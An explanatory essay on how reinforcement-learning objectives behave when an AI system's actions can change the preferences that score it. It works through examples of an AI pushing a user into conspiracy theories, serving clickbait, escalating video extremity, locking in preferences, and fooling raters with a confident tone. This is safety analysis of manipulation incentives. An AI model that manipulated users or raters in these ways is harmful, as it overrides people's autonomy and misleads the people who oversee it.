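# Myopic and non-myopic reward objectives when actions can change preferences

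## What changes when actions can alter the preferences that judge them

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive a number called a reward, and adjust to collect more of it. The reward usually stands in for what some person wants, and designers mostly treat what that person wants as fixed. But what people want changes, and a system that talks to someone every day, or picks what they read, is one of the things that change it. Such a system can earn reward by giving people what they want or by changing what they want. Which approach earns more reward depends on how far ahead the system's objective adds up reward, and on whose judgement, at what time, determines the reward.

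*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier request, which she made in anticipation of this situation, or her current one. Training can make the case harder. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her health worries turned out to satisfy her more than urging her to eat well. The assistant then ignores her first request and supports a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made that request.

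### The ordinary model, with one fixed reward

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $s$ (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions $a$, a transition rule $T(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ that gives a number to each action and its outcome. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the objective adds up reward. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total:

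$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

With a horizon of $H=1$, only the immediate reward counts, while with $H=100$ a loss now can be worth taking for a gain at step 60. The modeller decides what counts as a step. For a chatbot, it might be a whole reply or a single word fragment, so "one step ahead" can describe very different systems.

Actions in this model can change $s$ but never $R$. That assumption is harmless for a chess program but strong for an assistant, and it is common. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes at least two ways in which methods for aligning AI with human values still treat those values as stationary.

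*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychological evidence that people's preferences can shift. After choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preference was weak. They rate the same medical treatment more favourably when it is described by survival rates instead of death rates. In one Facebook experiment, altering the feeds of 689,003 people changed the emotions they expressed. None of these studies involves a system that learned to influence people to gain reward, but they do show that people can be influenced in ways such a system could use.

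### Letting the reward function move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues extend the MDP to a dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP. It adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ is whatever in a person fixes how they evaluate things at a given time, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The single reward function becomes a family, $R_\theta$, with one member for each cognitive state. The transition rule becomes

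$$T(s',\theta'|s,\theta,a)$$

so that one action can change the world, the person, or both. When Alice's assistant sends her a soothing message about cholesterol, the contents of her fridge stay as they were and $\theta$ moves.

The term is "cognitive state" rather than "preferences" for a practical reason. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would output if applied to that person now. Such techniques infer wants from behaviour or feedback, but their output also reflects much besides wants. They can infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that people "prefer" clickbait because they click on it. Carroll and colleagues grant that a change of belief should not really count as a change of reward, but doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two in practice.

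Kanwal and Tran formally separate preferences from beliefs, using one variable for each. If the assistant lies to Alice about what is in the fries, their model can represent the effect as a change in belief alone, whereas the broader definition treats it as a new $\theta$. Her ratings of the fries go up either way. Nobody observes either variable directly, so the system has to infer both from what she says and does.

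The family $R_\theta$ has a feature that is easy to miss: each member can judge any action, including actions taken while the person was in some other cognitive state. An example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues depends on this. At each step an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which puts him in an "influenced" state, or do nothing, which returns him to his "natural" one. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

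| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob assigns −100 to being shown the material, even when he would already be a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, always doing nothing scores 30 by natural Bob's preferences and −300 by influenced Bob's. Always showing the material scores −300 by natural Bob's preferences and 300 by influenced Bob's.

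No policy is best for both Bobs, so their case is what the paper calls normatively ambiguous. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no policy maximises expected total reward under every reachable reward function, where "reachable" means that some policy has a chance of bringing it about. A case can be ambiguous even if the selves agree on some things. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, but the cook and the teacher each prefer their own career.

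Someone still has to choose which $\theta$ scores each step, even if Bob's state of mind is treated as part of the world. Putting $\theta$ inside $s$ does give an ordinary MDP with one reward function that depends on Bob, so a natural objection is that no new machinery is needed. Carroll and colleagues answer that this move either leaves the choice open or makes it without argument. The obvious reading is that Bob's $\theta$ at each step scores that step, but that is already a substantive choice, which gives natural Bob no say over what happens once he has changed.

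The objection is partly right. The paper proves that once someone has chosen a way of scoring whole histories, an ordinary MDP whose state includes the history has the same best policies. So a DR-MDP poses no new kind of optimisation problem. It is useful because it makes designers choose explicitly which preferences to evaluate actions by, a choice they can make without noticing in the ordinary notation.

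### Influence, and the trouble with "doing nothing"

Judging whether a system influenced someone requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare against an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always takes a "do nothing" action. The natural reward evolution is the course that the person's reward function would follow under that policy. Because people also change unpredictably on their own, it is formally a probability distribution over sequences $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{H-1}$. A policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution.

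An objective creates an influence incentive when *every* policy that is best under it changes how the person's preferences would naturally evolve. Scoring all three steps by influenced Bob's numbers creates this incentive, because the only best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, while scoring them by natural Bob's numbers does not.

The definition is deliberately broad. An objective that rewards an agent only for acting at random makes no reference to people, but the random actions may well push people off their natural course. If they do, the definition counts this as an influence incentive. An older, narrower notion, the "instrumental control incentive", would not include this case. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) describes that notion as a causal path from the agent's actions to its payoff that runs through the thing influenced.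 The broader definition also includes side effects, which seems right if the concern is what happens to the person. However, it does not distinguish side effects from strategies, and someone trying to repair the system would want to know which had occurred.

The inaction policy is the weak point because it is hard to define for some systems. "Do nothing" has a fairly clear meaning for an assistant that can stay silent, but a news feed has to put something at the top. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify some content have compared them with posts in reverse chronological order, other recommender systems, random recommendations and no platform at all, and the choice of baseline can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher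 well-being. Facebook therefore had an influence compared with no platform, but it might have had hardly any compared with a rival feed. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They keep the baseline as a tool for theory and advise extra caution wherever it is hard to define.

Using the person's starting point as the baseline would be simpler but worse, because people change even when no one manipulates them. A good news service, for example, changes some of its readers' beliefs over a year.

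### Influence is not yet manipulation

Influence in this sense is a neutral term. Kanwal and Tran go further and hold that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, because any design makes some choices easier than others. Manipulation is a narrower idea and a more contested one. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues sorts the existing definitions along four axes:

- **Incentives:** whether changing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training.
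- **Intent:** whether it makes sense to understand the system as planning around the effect its behaviour will have. The paper is explicit that this implies nothing about machine minds.
- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the attempt to change them. This is one way to separate manipulation from persuasion, where people generally know that someone is trying to change their mind.
- **Harm:** whether the person ends up worse off, which again needs a baseline.

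An incentive to manipulate does not guarantee manipulation, since training may never find a strategy that exploits it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, as when a language model picks up manipulative habits from the text it learned to imitate. Whether manipulation is harmful can also be unclear. Changing an organ-donor form from opt-in to opt-out greatly raises registration because of people's inertia. One could call this beneficial manipulation, or say that bypassing people's deliberation is itself the harm. The paper reports no consensus definition.

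The DR-MDP formalism cannot determine which preference changes are legitimate, so that judgement has to come from outside it. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at 100, even for times when she is tired. Many people find a nudge to exercise far more acceptable than a push into conspiracy theories, even though the mathematics is the same.

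### Whose judgement is changing

Alice is both the assistant's user and the source of its reward, but in many real systems these are different people. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate outputs and a model of their ratings supplies the reward. The rater, or evaluator, may be a paid annotator reading someone else's conversation. The direct incentive is then to influence the annotator, as Carroll and colleagues point out, although similar methods may also work on the user. For example, a confident tone that hides an error can win a high rating without changing the user's preferences.

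The agent's own reward function, the rule that currently steers it, can change while the preferences of everyone involved stay the same, as when developers retrain a deployed assistant on a corrected reward. It can also stay the same when people's preferences change. For example, Alice gives up meat in June, but her assistant keeps following the reward model it learned in March. The agent's actions may also affect its reward function, such as when odd behaviour prompts the developers to retrain it. One can reuse the notation by letting $\theta$ label the agent's rule instead of a person's state of mind, but the practical worry is then whether the agent would invite, resist or ignore a change to itself.

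### Two meanings of "myopic"

Researchers call an objective "myopic" in two unrelated senses. In reinforcement learning, the word usually refers to the horizon. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a myopic training method, describes a myopically optimised agent as one that considers only the reward of its next action. Such an agent has a single-step objective ($H=1$).

Economists who study changing tastes have used "myopic" differently. *Myopic Separability*, a paper on consumer choice, traces this usage to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. In Strotz's sense, a consumer with a myopic plan chooses all present and future consumption according to today's preferences and ignores the possibility that they will change. A plan can be myopic in this sense even if it covers decades. A plainer name for this is current-reward evaluation, which means judging the whole future by the reward function held now,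 even if that function will change.

A two-evening example shows how the two objectives can differ. Alice's assistant can order her a salad tonight and another tomorrow, or it can give her a cooking lesson tonight so that she can cook for herself tomorrow. Tonight, Alice loves the idea of cooking, but the lesson will put her off it.

| Plan | Tonight | Tomorrow, judged by tonight's Alice | Tomorrow, judged by tomorrow's Alice |
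|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, then salad | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lesson, then cooking | 1 | 8 | 0 |

A single-step objective favors the salad because it counts only tonight's reward, which is 3 for the salad and 1 for the lesson. Current-reward evaluation over both evenings favors the lesson, 9 to 6. An objective that scored each evening by Alice's preferences on that evening would favor the salad again, 6 to 1.

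Current-reward evaluation has a further complication, because the current reward function changes over time. If the assistant keeps using tonight's reward function, it has Alice cook tomorrow even though she has come to dislike cooking. If it replans tomorrow with the reward function she has then, it orders a salad instead, and the lesson is wasted.

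## Which version of the reward judges each step

Most objectives for an agent that can change someone's preferences come from one formula with a blank in it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{?}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

The subscript on the reward specifies which cognitive state is used to judge each step. When a team trains a system in the ordinary way, that state depends on whom the team asks for ratings and when.

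### Filling in the blank

In the formulas below, $R_\theta(t)$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, the score that cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$.

Real-time reward scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t)$$

Bob judges each day by the preferences he has that day. This is appealing because whoever lives through a moment seems the right person to judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already maximise something close to this. These systems are usually rewarded for engagement, such as clicks, and a user's clicks depend on their cognitive state at the time. The match is only approximate, partly because it depends on the system's record of a user being rich enough to reveal that state.

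Initial reward scores every step by the state the person was in at the start:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(t)$$

This objective evaluates every later step using the person's preferences at a single moment. On one reading of common practice, developers get this objective when they learn a model of what a user wants and then train a system to maximise that fixed model over long interactions. It looks safe because the person's later preferences don't affect the reward, so the system seems to gain nothing by changing them.

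Final reward hands the whole history to whoever the person has become by the end:

$$U_{\text{FR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

The argument for using the person's final preferences is that people often understand what they wanted only afterwards. The subscript is $H$, not $H-1$, so these are the preferences the person has after the last action. This timing matters a great deal when there is only one step, because the action can change the preferences used to evaluate it.

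A single-step objective drops the sum. At each step $t$, the agent picks the action with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]$$

The present person judges, and judges only what the system is doing now. This is real-time reward with $H=1$, applied afresh at every step.

The last objective is current-reward evaluation with replanning. At step $t$, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

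$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H-1} R_{\theta_t}(\tau)\right]$$

In this formula, the index $\tau$ runs over future steps while $t$ stays fixed, so the agent judges all $H$ steps of a plan by the person's current preferences, $\theta_t$. It takes the first action of the best plan, moves to step $t+1$, and plans again using the preferences the person has then. Each version of the person's preferences therefore governs the plan only until the next replanning. The first plan is the same one that the initial-reward objective would produce, and the two objectives differ only once the person has changed. Carroll and colleagues note that this is essentially a procedure Everitt and colleagues had described for agents whose own reward function may change.

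In the first three formulas, $H$ is the length of the whole interaction, but in the replanning formula it is how far ahead the agent looks, and the interaction can go on indefinitely. Real-time and final reward can also work with a moving window of this kind.

### Starting with natural Bob

Bob's case is small enough to put through all five. Natural Bob, again, scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100, while influenced Bob scores them at −100 and 100. Each action settles which Bob is there at the next step. (The 10 is the figure that Carroll and colleagues print for Diana's identical case.)

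Suppose Bob starts out natural and the system shows him conspiracy theories three times. Under real-time reward, natural Bob judges the first showing and gives it −100. By the second showing he is influenced, and he gives the second and third showings 100 each. The three rewards add up to 100. If the system had done nothing, he would have given it 10 each time, for a total of 30.

| Objective | What the system does | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 10 |
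|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, initial or final | Always nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Real-time | Always conspiracy theories | −100 | 0 | 100 | 800 |
| Initial | Always conspiracy theories | −100 | −200 | −300 | −1,000 |
| Final | Always conspiracy theories | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |

Doing nothing earns the same under all three objectives, because Bob stays natural and the same version of his reward function judges every step. Mixing the two actions never earns more than the better of the two constant policies, so the table is enough to find the best behaviour.

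Under real-time reward, inaction scores higher over one or two steps, and influence scores higher over three or more. Natural Bob's objection subtracts 100 only once, because he is then replaced by a successor who adds 100 at each step. Making the objection ten times as strong, at −1,000, would only move the switch from three steps to thirteen.

Carroll and colleagues are inconsistent about the horizon at which influence becomes optimal. Their main text puts it above two steps. One appendix table says influence is optimal for Bob at every horizon, and another has it starting at two steps for Bob but three for Diana, although their numbers are the same. The arithmetic supports the main text, and any value for inaction above 0 and below about 33 puts the switch at three steps. Influence would be optimal at every horizon under final reward, or if Bob were already influenced when the system met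 him.

Under real-time reward, whether the system influences Bob depends on how far ahead it plans, not on how long the interaction lasts. A system that plans only two steps ahead compares 20 with 0 and does nothing. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it can leave Bob alone for a thousand steps. A system that plans three steps ahead starts influencing him immediately.

Final reward can favor changing Bob's preferences even when only one step remains. If the system does nothing, natural Bob judges the step and gives it 10. If it shows him a conspiracy theory, the Bob this produces judges the step and gives it 100. Natural Bob would give the second option −100, but that rating never enters the calculation. The subscript $H$ matters because it makes the judge Bob as he is after the last action. If the judge were Bob as he was just before that action, one-step final reward would be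 the same as one-step initial reward, and the system would leave him alone.

Under the single-step objective, the agent compares 10 with −100, does nothing, and faces the same comparison at the next step. If it instead replans by current-reward evaluation, it compares $10H$ with $-100H$ and also does nothing, however far ahead it plans. The choices are the same because Bob's world has no state apart from Bob, so no action now can set up a better position later. Alice's cooking lesson could do so, and the two methods led to different choices in her case.

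So if natural Bob were the only case to consider, initial reward, the single-step objective and replanning would all look safe.

### Starting with influenced Bob

Now suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, perhaps because an earlier version of the system or his brother made him one. If the current system did nothing, he would return to his natural state after one step.

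Over three steps, real-time reward gives 300 for showing Bob more of the material and −80 for doing nothing. The −80 is the sum of −100 from influenced Bob for the first step and 10 from natural Bob for each of the next two. For the same two choices, initial reward gives 300 and −300, and final reward gives 300 and 30. The single-step comparison is 100 against −100, and replanning multiplies both numbers by $H$.

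All five objectives therefore keep Bob influenced. He would not have stayed influenced under inaction, so all five have an influence incentive in this case, including the three that were harmless in the previous one. The single-step objective gives no weight to Bob's preferences tomorrow. It favors showing him conspiracy theories because he likes them today, and seeing them causes him to like them tomorrow too.

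Reward lock-in means keeping a person's reward function as it is when it would otherwise have changed. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term from "value lock-in", which writers on the long-term future use for the possibility that advanced AI might fix a whole society's values in place. Their version concerns one person during their interaction with one system. Strictly, it applies only to influenced Bob, because natural Bob would have stayed natural anyway.

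They raise it mainly as an objection to initial reward. Suppose influenced Bob, by some small chance, wakes up one morning with his natural preferences and now scores conspiracy theories at −100. Single-step and replanning systems both use his present preferences, so they leave him alone. A system that maximises initial reward still uses the preferences Bob had at the start, and its formula has no term for his present objection, so it shows him the material again and returns him to his influenced state.

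The same thing could happen less dramatically with a therapy chatbot. In another example from the paper, developers learn a personalised reward model for a user, Charlie, while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. They then train the chatbot to maximise reward under that model over long conversations. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was going to question them later. Much of the point of therapy is to help clients revise their earlier views, and initial reward gives no credit for that.

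Lock-in can also involve getting in someone's way. Carroll and colleagues describe a thought experiment set in *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person wants a high score but also enjoys some jobs more than others, with weight $\theta$ on bringing onions to the pot and $1-\theta$ on bringing plates. Doing a job makes them like it more. Bringing an onion moves $\theta$ halfway towards 1, and bringing a plate halves $\theta$.

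Both the initial reward and the real-time reward can give the robot a reason to interfere with a person finding out what they enjoy. Suppose the person starts at $\theta=0$, caring only about plates. They wander into a far corner of the kitchen, find nothing there they want, and notice that they could carry an onion back with almost no effort. This would raise the score, but it would also move $\theta$ to ½, and they would then prefer a way of working in which they handle more onions. The initial reward counts this as a loss, so the robot has a reason to block them from putting that one onion in the pot. Under real-time reward, the robot has a reason to encourage the change. Each soup takes three onions and only one plate, so someone who loves onions can get up to two more points per soup, and the robot gains by blocking the plates until the person gives in and learns to like onions.

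Initial reward does not even guarantee lock-in of the starting preferences. Sometimes the best way to satisfy those preferences also causes the person to lose them. For example, if a man wants to be a poet but would hate the life, helping him become one would make him stop wanting it.

### Asking again

An obvious fix for lock-in is to replace the reward model with a newly learned one when it goes out of date, whether every month or every minute. Replanning by current-reward evaluation is the limiting case, in which the system consults the person again at each step.

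*Static vs Dynamic Alignment* uses plainer names for the contrast. Under static alignment, an AI follows what someone wanted at the time of training, while under dynamic alignment it follows what they currently want, even as that changes. The paper concludes that training will most likely produce static alignment, but that dynamic alignment would be preferable.

The accident with Bob supports that preference, though less than it seems to. Only a system that keeps up with Bob will notice that he has changed his mind, but he changed it by chance. Without such an accident, the system keeps showing influenced Bob conspiracy theories, asking whether he wants more, and hearing that he does, so every update confirms the last one. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about periodic retraining, noting that a person who is locked in may simply express the same preference again. Asking again helps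 when someone's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the system, and much less when the system is keeping them from changing.

Replanning can also have a drawback. Suppose natural Bob's brother turns him into a conspiracy theorist halfway through. A system using the initial reward still evaluates outcomes by natural Bob's preferences, so it does nothing, and Bob gradually returns to them. A replanning system continues the brother's influence. Whether this respects Bob's autonomy or fails to protect him depends on what one thinks of the brother's methods, but $\theta$ does not record how Bob came to be in his current state.

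### Could Bob's beliefs just be part of the world?

Putting $\theta$ into the state, as the earlier objection proposed, still leaves open which version of the reward judges each step. Let the enlarged state be $\dot{s}_t=(s_t,\theta_t)$, with a single reward function $R(\dot{s}_t,a_t,\dot{s}_{t+1})$. Suppose the system shows natural Bob a conspiracy theory and he becomes influenced. The reward function must assign one number to this transition, but Bob's preferences before and after it disagree. If we use his earlier preferences, the number is −100 and the result is real-time reward, under which influencing him is optimal only when at least three steps remain. If we use his later preferences, the number is 100, and influencing him is optimal even with one step left. Both choices give a valid MDP with one unchanging reward function, but their optimal actions are opposite when one step remains.

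Most people would write −100 without thinking about it. That may be the better choice, but it adopts real-time reward without arguing for it, which is what Carroll and colleagues object to. Someone who insists that the enlarged state is neutral has to leave the entry blank, so the same value is still missing.

The enlarged state makes some objectives easier to write down than others. Real-time reward needs only the current $\theta$. Initial reward also needs a record of Bob's initial $\theta$ if the system is to serve people who start out differently. Final reward can be computed from two running totals, one scoring the history as natural Bob would and the other as influenced Bob would. At the end, the system receives the total that matches the Bob who exists then. The general construction, which keeps the whole history in the state, gives no reward until the last step and then gives the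 value of the trajectory. This works for all three objectives, so the fact that real-time reward already looks like an MDP is not a reason to prefer it, though it may explain why designers end up with it so often.

A bolder defender would accept real-time reward on its merits. If influenced Bob really gets 100 out of every step, then over ten steps he is better off as a conspiracy theorist, by 800 to 100, whatever he thought beforehand. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument relies on two contested assumptions. The first is that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments, which they more or less grant, since all their objectives are sums. The second is that natural Bob's and influenced Bob's numbers are on the same scale.

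The results depend mostly on the second assumption. If we divide all of influenced Bob's scores by twenty, he gives 5 to conspiracy theories and −5 to inaction, and his preferences keep the same order and relative strengths. But real-time reward now never favours influencing natural Bob, since $-100+5(H-1)$ is always less than $10H$, and neither does final reward, since $5H$ is less than $10H$. Initial reward, the single-step objective and replanning behave as before, because each compares one Bob's scores only with that same Bob's scores. Real-time and final reward therefore favoured turning natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist because of how the two Bobs' scores were scaled relative to each other, and methods that infer rewards from behaviour give little reason to trust that scaling.

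Natural Bob could try to protect himself by scoring the influence lower. If he knows that the horizon is ten steps, he can score the first showing at −801, which brings the total for influence down to 99, just below the 100 for inaction. But if influenced Bob may also change his score, he can raise it from 100 to 200 a step, which brings the total back up to 999, and neither has any reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and conclude that the numbers can't settle the disagreement if each self may choose them to get the result it wants.

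They also construct a case in which maximizing real-time reward goes against what the person wants in every state. In state A, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In state B, which the influence brings about, the same person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction by the same margin. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0, 20 and 25, or 45 in all, because the person scores both actions higher in state B. Carroll and colleagues admit that B can be read as simply a happier state, so that the system benefits the person by bringing it about, but they favour the preference both selves share over a total that neither endorses. That seems right at least for an assistant, whose job is to do what someone wants rather than move them to whichever state yields the highest scores.

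### How each objective treats Bob

The last column covers changes that the system did not cause, such as the chance recovery or the persuasive brother.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob starts natural | Bob starts influenced | Bob changes for outside reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | Present Bob, on the present step only | Leaves him alone | Keeps him influenced | Serves whichever Bob is there |
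| Real-time reward | Each step's Bob, on that step | Leaves him alone for H = 1 or 2, influences him from H = 3 | Keeps him influenced | Keeps him influenced, or makes him so again if three or more steps remain |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start, on every step | Leaves him alone | Keeps him influenced | Returns him to the Bob it started with |
| Final reward | Bob at the end, on every step | Influences him, even for H = 1 | Keeps him influenced | Keeps him influenced, or makes him so again |
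| Replanning by current-reward evaluation | Present Bob, on the next H steps | Leaves him alone | Keeps him influenced | Serves whichever Bob is there |

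## How looking one step ahead can favour manipulation

The single-step objective left natural Bob alone because he disliked the conspiracy theories the moment he saw them. Researchers who recommend short horizons make a more general argument. The person is already in state $\theta_t$ when the agent acts, so the action can change only $\theta_{t+1}$ and later states. Since the action is scored only under $\theta_t$, a single-step agent gains nothing by making the person easier to please later. An agent that adds up reward over many steps can benefit from changing someone's tastes because it also counts the later rewards.

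The argument correctly shows that the agent isn't rewarded for changing the person, but this doesn't rule out manipulation, because the agent isn't penalised for it either. If the most pleasing action right now also changes the person for the worse, the agent still takes it.

Carroll and colleagues found that earlier work disagreed about horizon length. Some papers recommended keeping systems myopic, others gave examples in which a horizon of one step already favours influence, and work at YouTube suggested that a longer horizon can remove some kinds of influence. These views can all be correct, because different kinds of influence increase reward at different times.

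### Reward now, cost later

Clickbait is the simplest case. Carroll and colleagues model a feed that can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher reward at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the feed, which lowers later rewards.

Some illustrative numbers show how this works. A trusting reader scores clickbait at 5 and news at 4, while a disillusioned reader scores clickbait at 0 and news at 1. One piece of clickbait is enough to disillusion the reader and, for simplicity, the trust never comes back. If each step's reader scores that step, the totals are:

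| Plan | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News every time | 4 | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| Clickbait first, then news | 5 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| News until the last step, then clickbait | 5 | 9 | 13 | 41 |

A single-step system shows clickbait first because it earns 5 points, while news earns 4. The reader is then disillusioned, so clickbait would earn 0 and news 1, and the system switches to news. Over ten steps it collects 14 points, when showing news every time would have earned 40. If the reader's trust recovered, the system would go back to clickbait. In the caption for their example, Carroll and colleagues describe a single-step system that chooses clickbait every time, but in their tables of best policies it switches to news, as it does here.

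Looking two steps ahead is enough to stop this, except at the last step. If the system plans for the interaction to end at step $H$, it saves the clickbait for that step, when lost trust can no longer reduce later rewards. If the interaction continues and the system always looks $H$ steps ahead, it keeps planning to show clickbait at the end of its window but never does, because the window moves forward with each step.

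According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, and its test of the idea succeeded.

The longer horizon helps only because the later steps are scored by the disillusioned reader's preferences. Under initial reward, the trusting reader's preferences score every step, even those after the reader has lost trust. Constant clickbait then earns $5H$ and constant news $4H$, so the system shows clickbait every time, however far ahead it looks. A system that replans by current-reward evaluation also shows clickbait at the first step, which destroys the reader's trust.

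### The reluctant poet

It is harder to know what to do when someone wants the thing that will change them, unlike the reader, who never asked for anything that would cause disillusionment. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate life as a poet once he was living it.

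The unhappy poet gives −10 to each step of his new life. Suppose ambitious Derek gives 10 to each step of becoming or being a poet and 0 to each step of staying as he is. The single-step system compares 10 with 0 and encourages him. A system that maximises initial reward over $H$ steps compares $10H$ with 0, so it also encourages him, and continues even after he comes to hate the life. Looking further ahead makes no difference because neither system uses the ratings of the Derek who regrets the choice.

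If we changed the poet's −10 to −1,000, both systems would still make the same choice. Carroll and colleagues use this to show that optimising initial reward can lead to arbitrarily bad real-time reward. The single-step system at least uses the unhappy Derek's preferences at the next step, but by then he is already a poet, and whether he can go back may depend on things like the job he gave up.

A system that maximises real-time reward over two steps has a reason to wait. Encouraging Derek now yields 10 and then −10, while leaving him alone for one step and encouraging him at the next yields 0 and then 10. As with clickbait, a system that always looks two steps ahead postpones the encouragement forever, while one with a known end waits until the last step to encourage him.

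Clickbait wrongs the reader more clearly than the assistant wrongs Derek. He accepted in advance that poetry might make him unhappy, as many people do when they take up hard vocations. Carroll and colleagues label the encouragement undesirable but say that such labels are their own judgement. The best reason to agree with them is that Derek accepted that he might be unhappy, but not that he might stop wanting to be a poet. Once he loses that ambition, he is still unhappy but no longer has what was supposed to justify the unhappiness.

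### Many small steps

In the clickbait and poetry examples, the harm happens in one step. A system that looks only one step ahead can also change someone greatly through a series of small changes, each of which the person approves.

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A viewer watches political videos, and $x$ measures how extreme a video they are used to, starting at 0. They most enjoy something slightly stronger than usual, so they score a video of extremity $y$ at

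$$R_x(y) = 10-(y-x-1)^2$$

After watching a video at level $y$, the viewer is used to that level, so $x$ becomes $y$. Doing nothing means showing another video at the usual level, which scores 9. A video one level up scores 10, so the single-step system always chooses the video one level up.

| Step | Extremity of the video | Score from the viewer at that step | Score from the viewer at the start |
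|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −71 |

Over ten steps, the viewers who watch the videos give them 100 points in total. The original viewer would give the same ten videos −185 points, and would give 90 points to ten videos at the usual level. That viewer would have refused the full set of ten but was asked only about the first video.

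A longer horizon does not prevent this escalation. Real-time reward favours the same sequence at any horizon because every step already earns the maximum of 10. Replanning by current-reward evaluation also produces this sequence. The first plan is to show videos of extremity 1 forever, but after one of them the viewer prefers extremity 2, so the next plan is to show those forever, and so on. Only initial reward stops at extremity 1, but it would also stop at level 1 if the videos were piano lessons of increasing difficulty. In both cases, a person's approval of each step does not establish that they approve of where the steps lead.

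The viewer's preferences drift in this example because they like things slightly stronger than usual. If they most enjoyed exactly what they were used to, the single-step system would not change their preferences.

### Preference drift in models of recommenders

Besides developing a taste for stronger material, people may drift towards liking whatever they see often. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models this effect mathematically. The recommender in the model is a contextual bandit, a kind of algorithm that news and music services use. It repeatedly picks an item for a user, observes the response, and updates its estimate of what such users like. It treats each response as a noisy measurement of fixed tastes, so it never plans to change them. In the model, however, each recommendation pulls the user's tastes towards the recommended item.

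The interaction is too random to analyse easily, so Lankireddy and colleagues derived deterministic equations that track its average behaviour over the long run and analysed those instead. Under certain conditions, the algorithm still learns what the population likes, even though it wrongly treats tastes as fixed. But users' long-term preferences depend heavily on how the algorithm balances exploration (trying items to learn about them) against exploitation (showing its current best guess). Algorithms that exploit more can polarise users and produce a "filter bubble", in which people see a narrowing range of things they already agree with.

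Nothing in this algorithm's objective rewards polarisation. A plausible explanation is a feedback loop, in which the system shows what a user seems to like, the user comes to like it more, and the system becomes more confident in showing it. Exploration interrupts this loop, but a strictly single-step system would not explore, because exploring gives up reward now for information that is useful later. These models would therefore predict the most polarisation for such a system.

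Lankireddy and colleagues review other models with similar results. Rossi and colleagues (2021) represented a user's opinion as a number between −1 and 1 and let a recommender choose between content from the two extremes. When the recommender chose less randomly, its recommendations became more effective and opinions became more polarised. In a model by Kalimeris and colleagues (2021), engagement rose as people's preferences became less diverse.

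These results follow from assumptions about how people respond, so they are not evidence that people do so. All the models I have described so far are compatible with people's real tastes barely changing.

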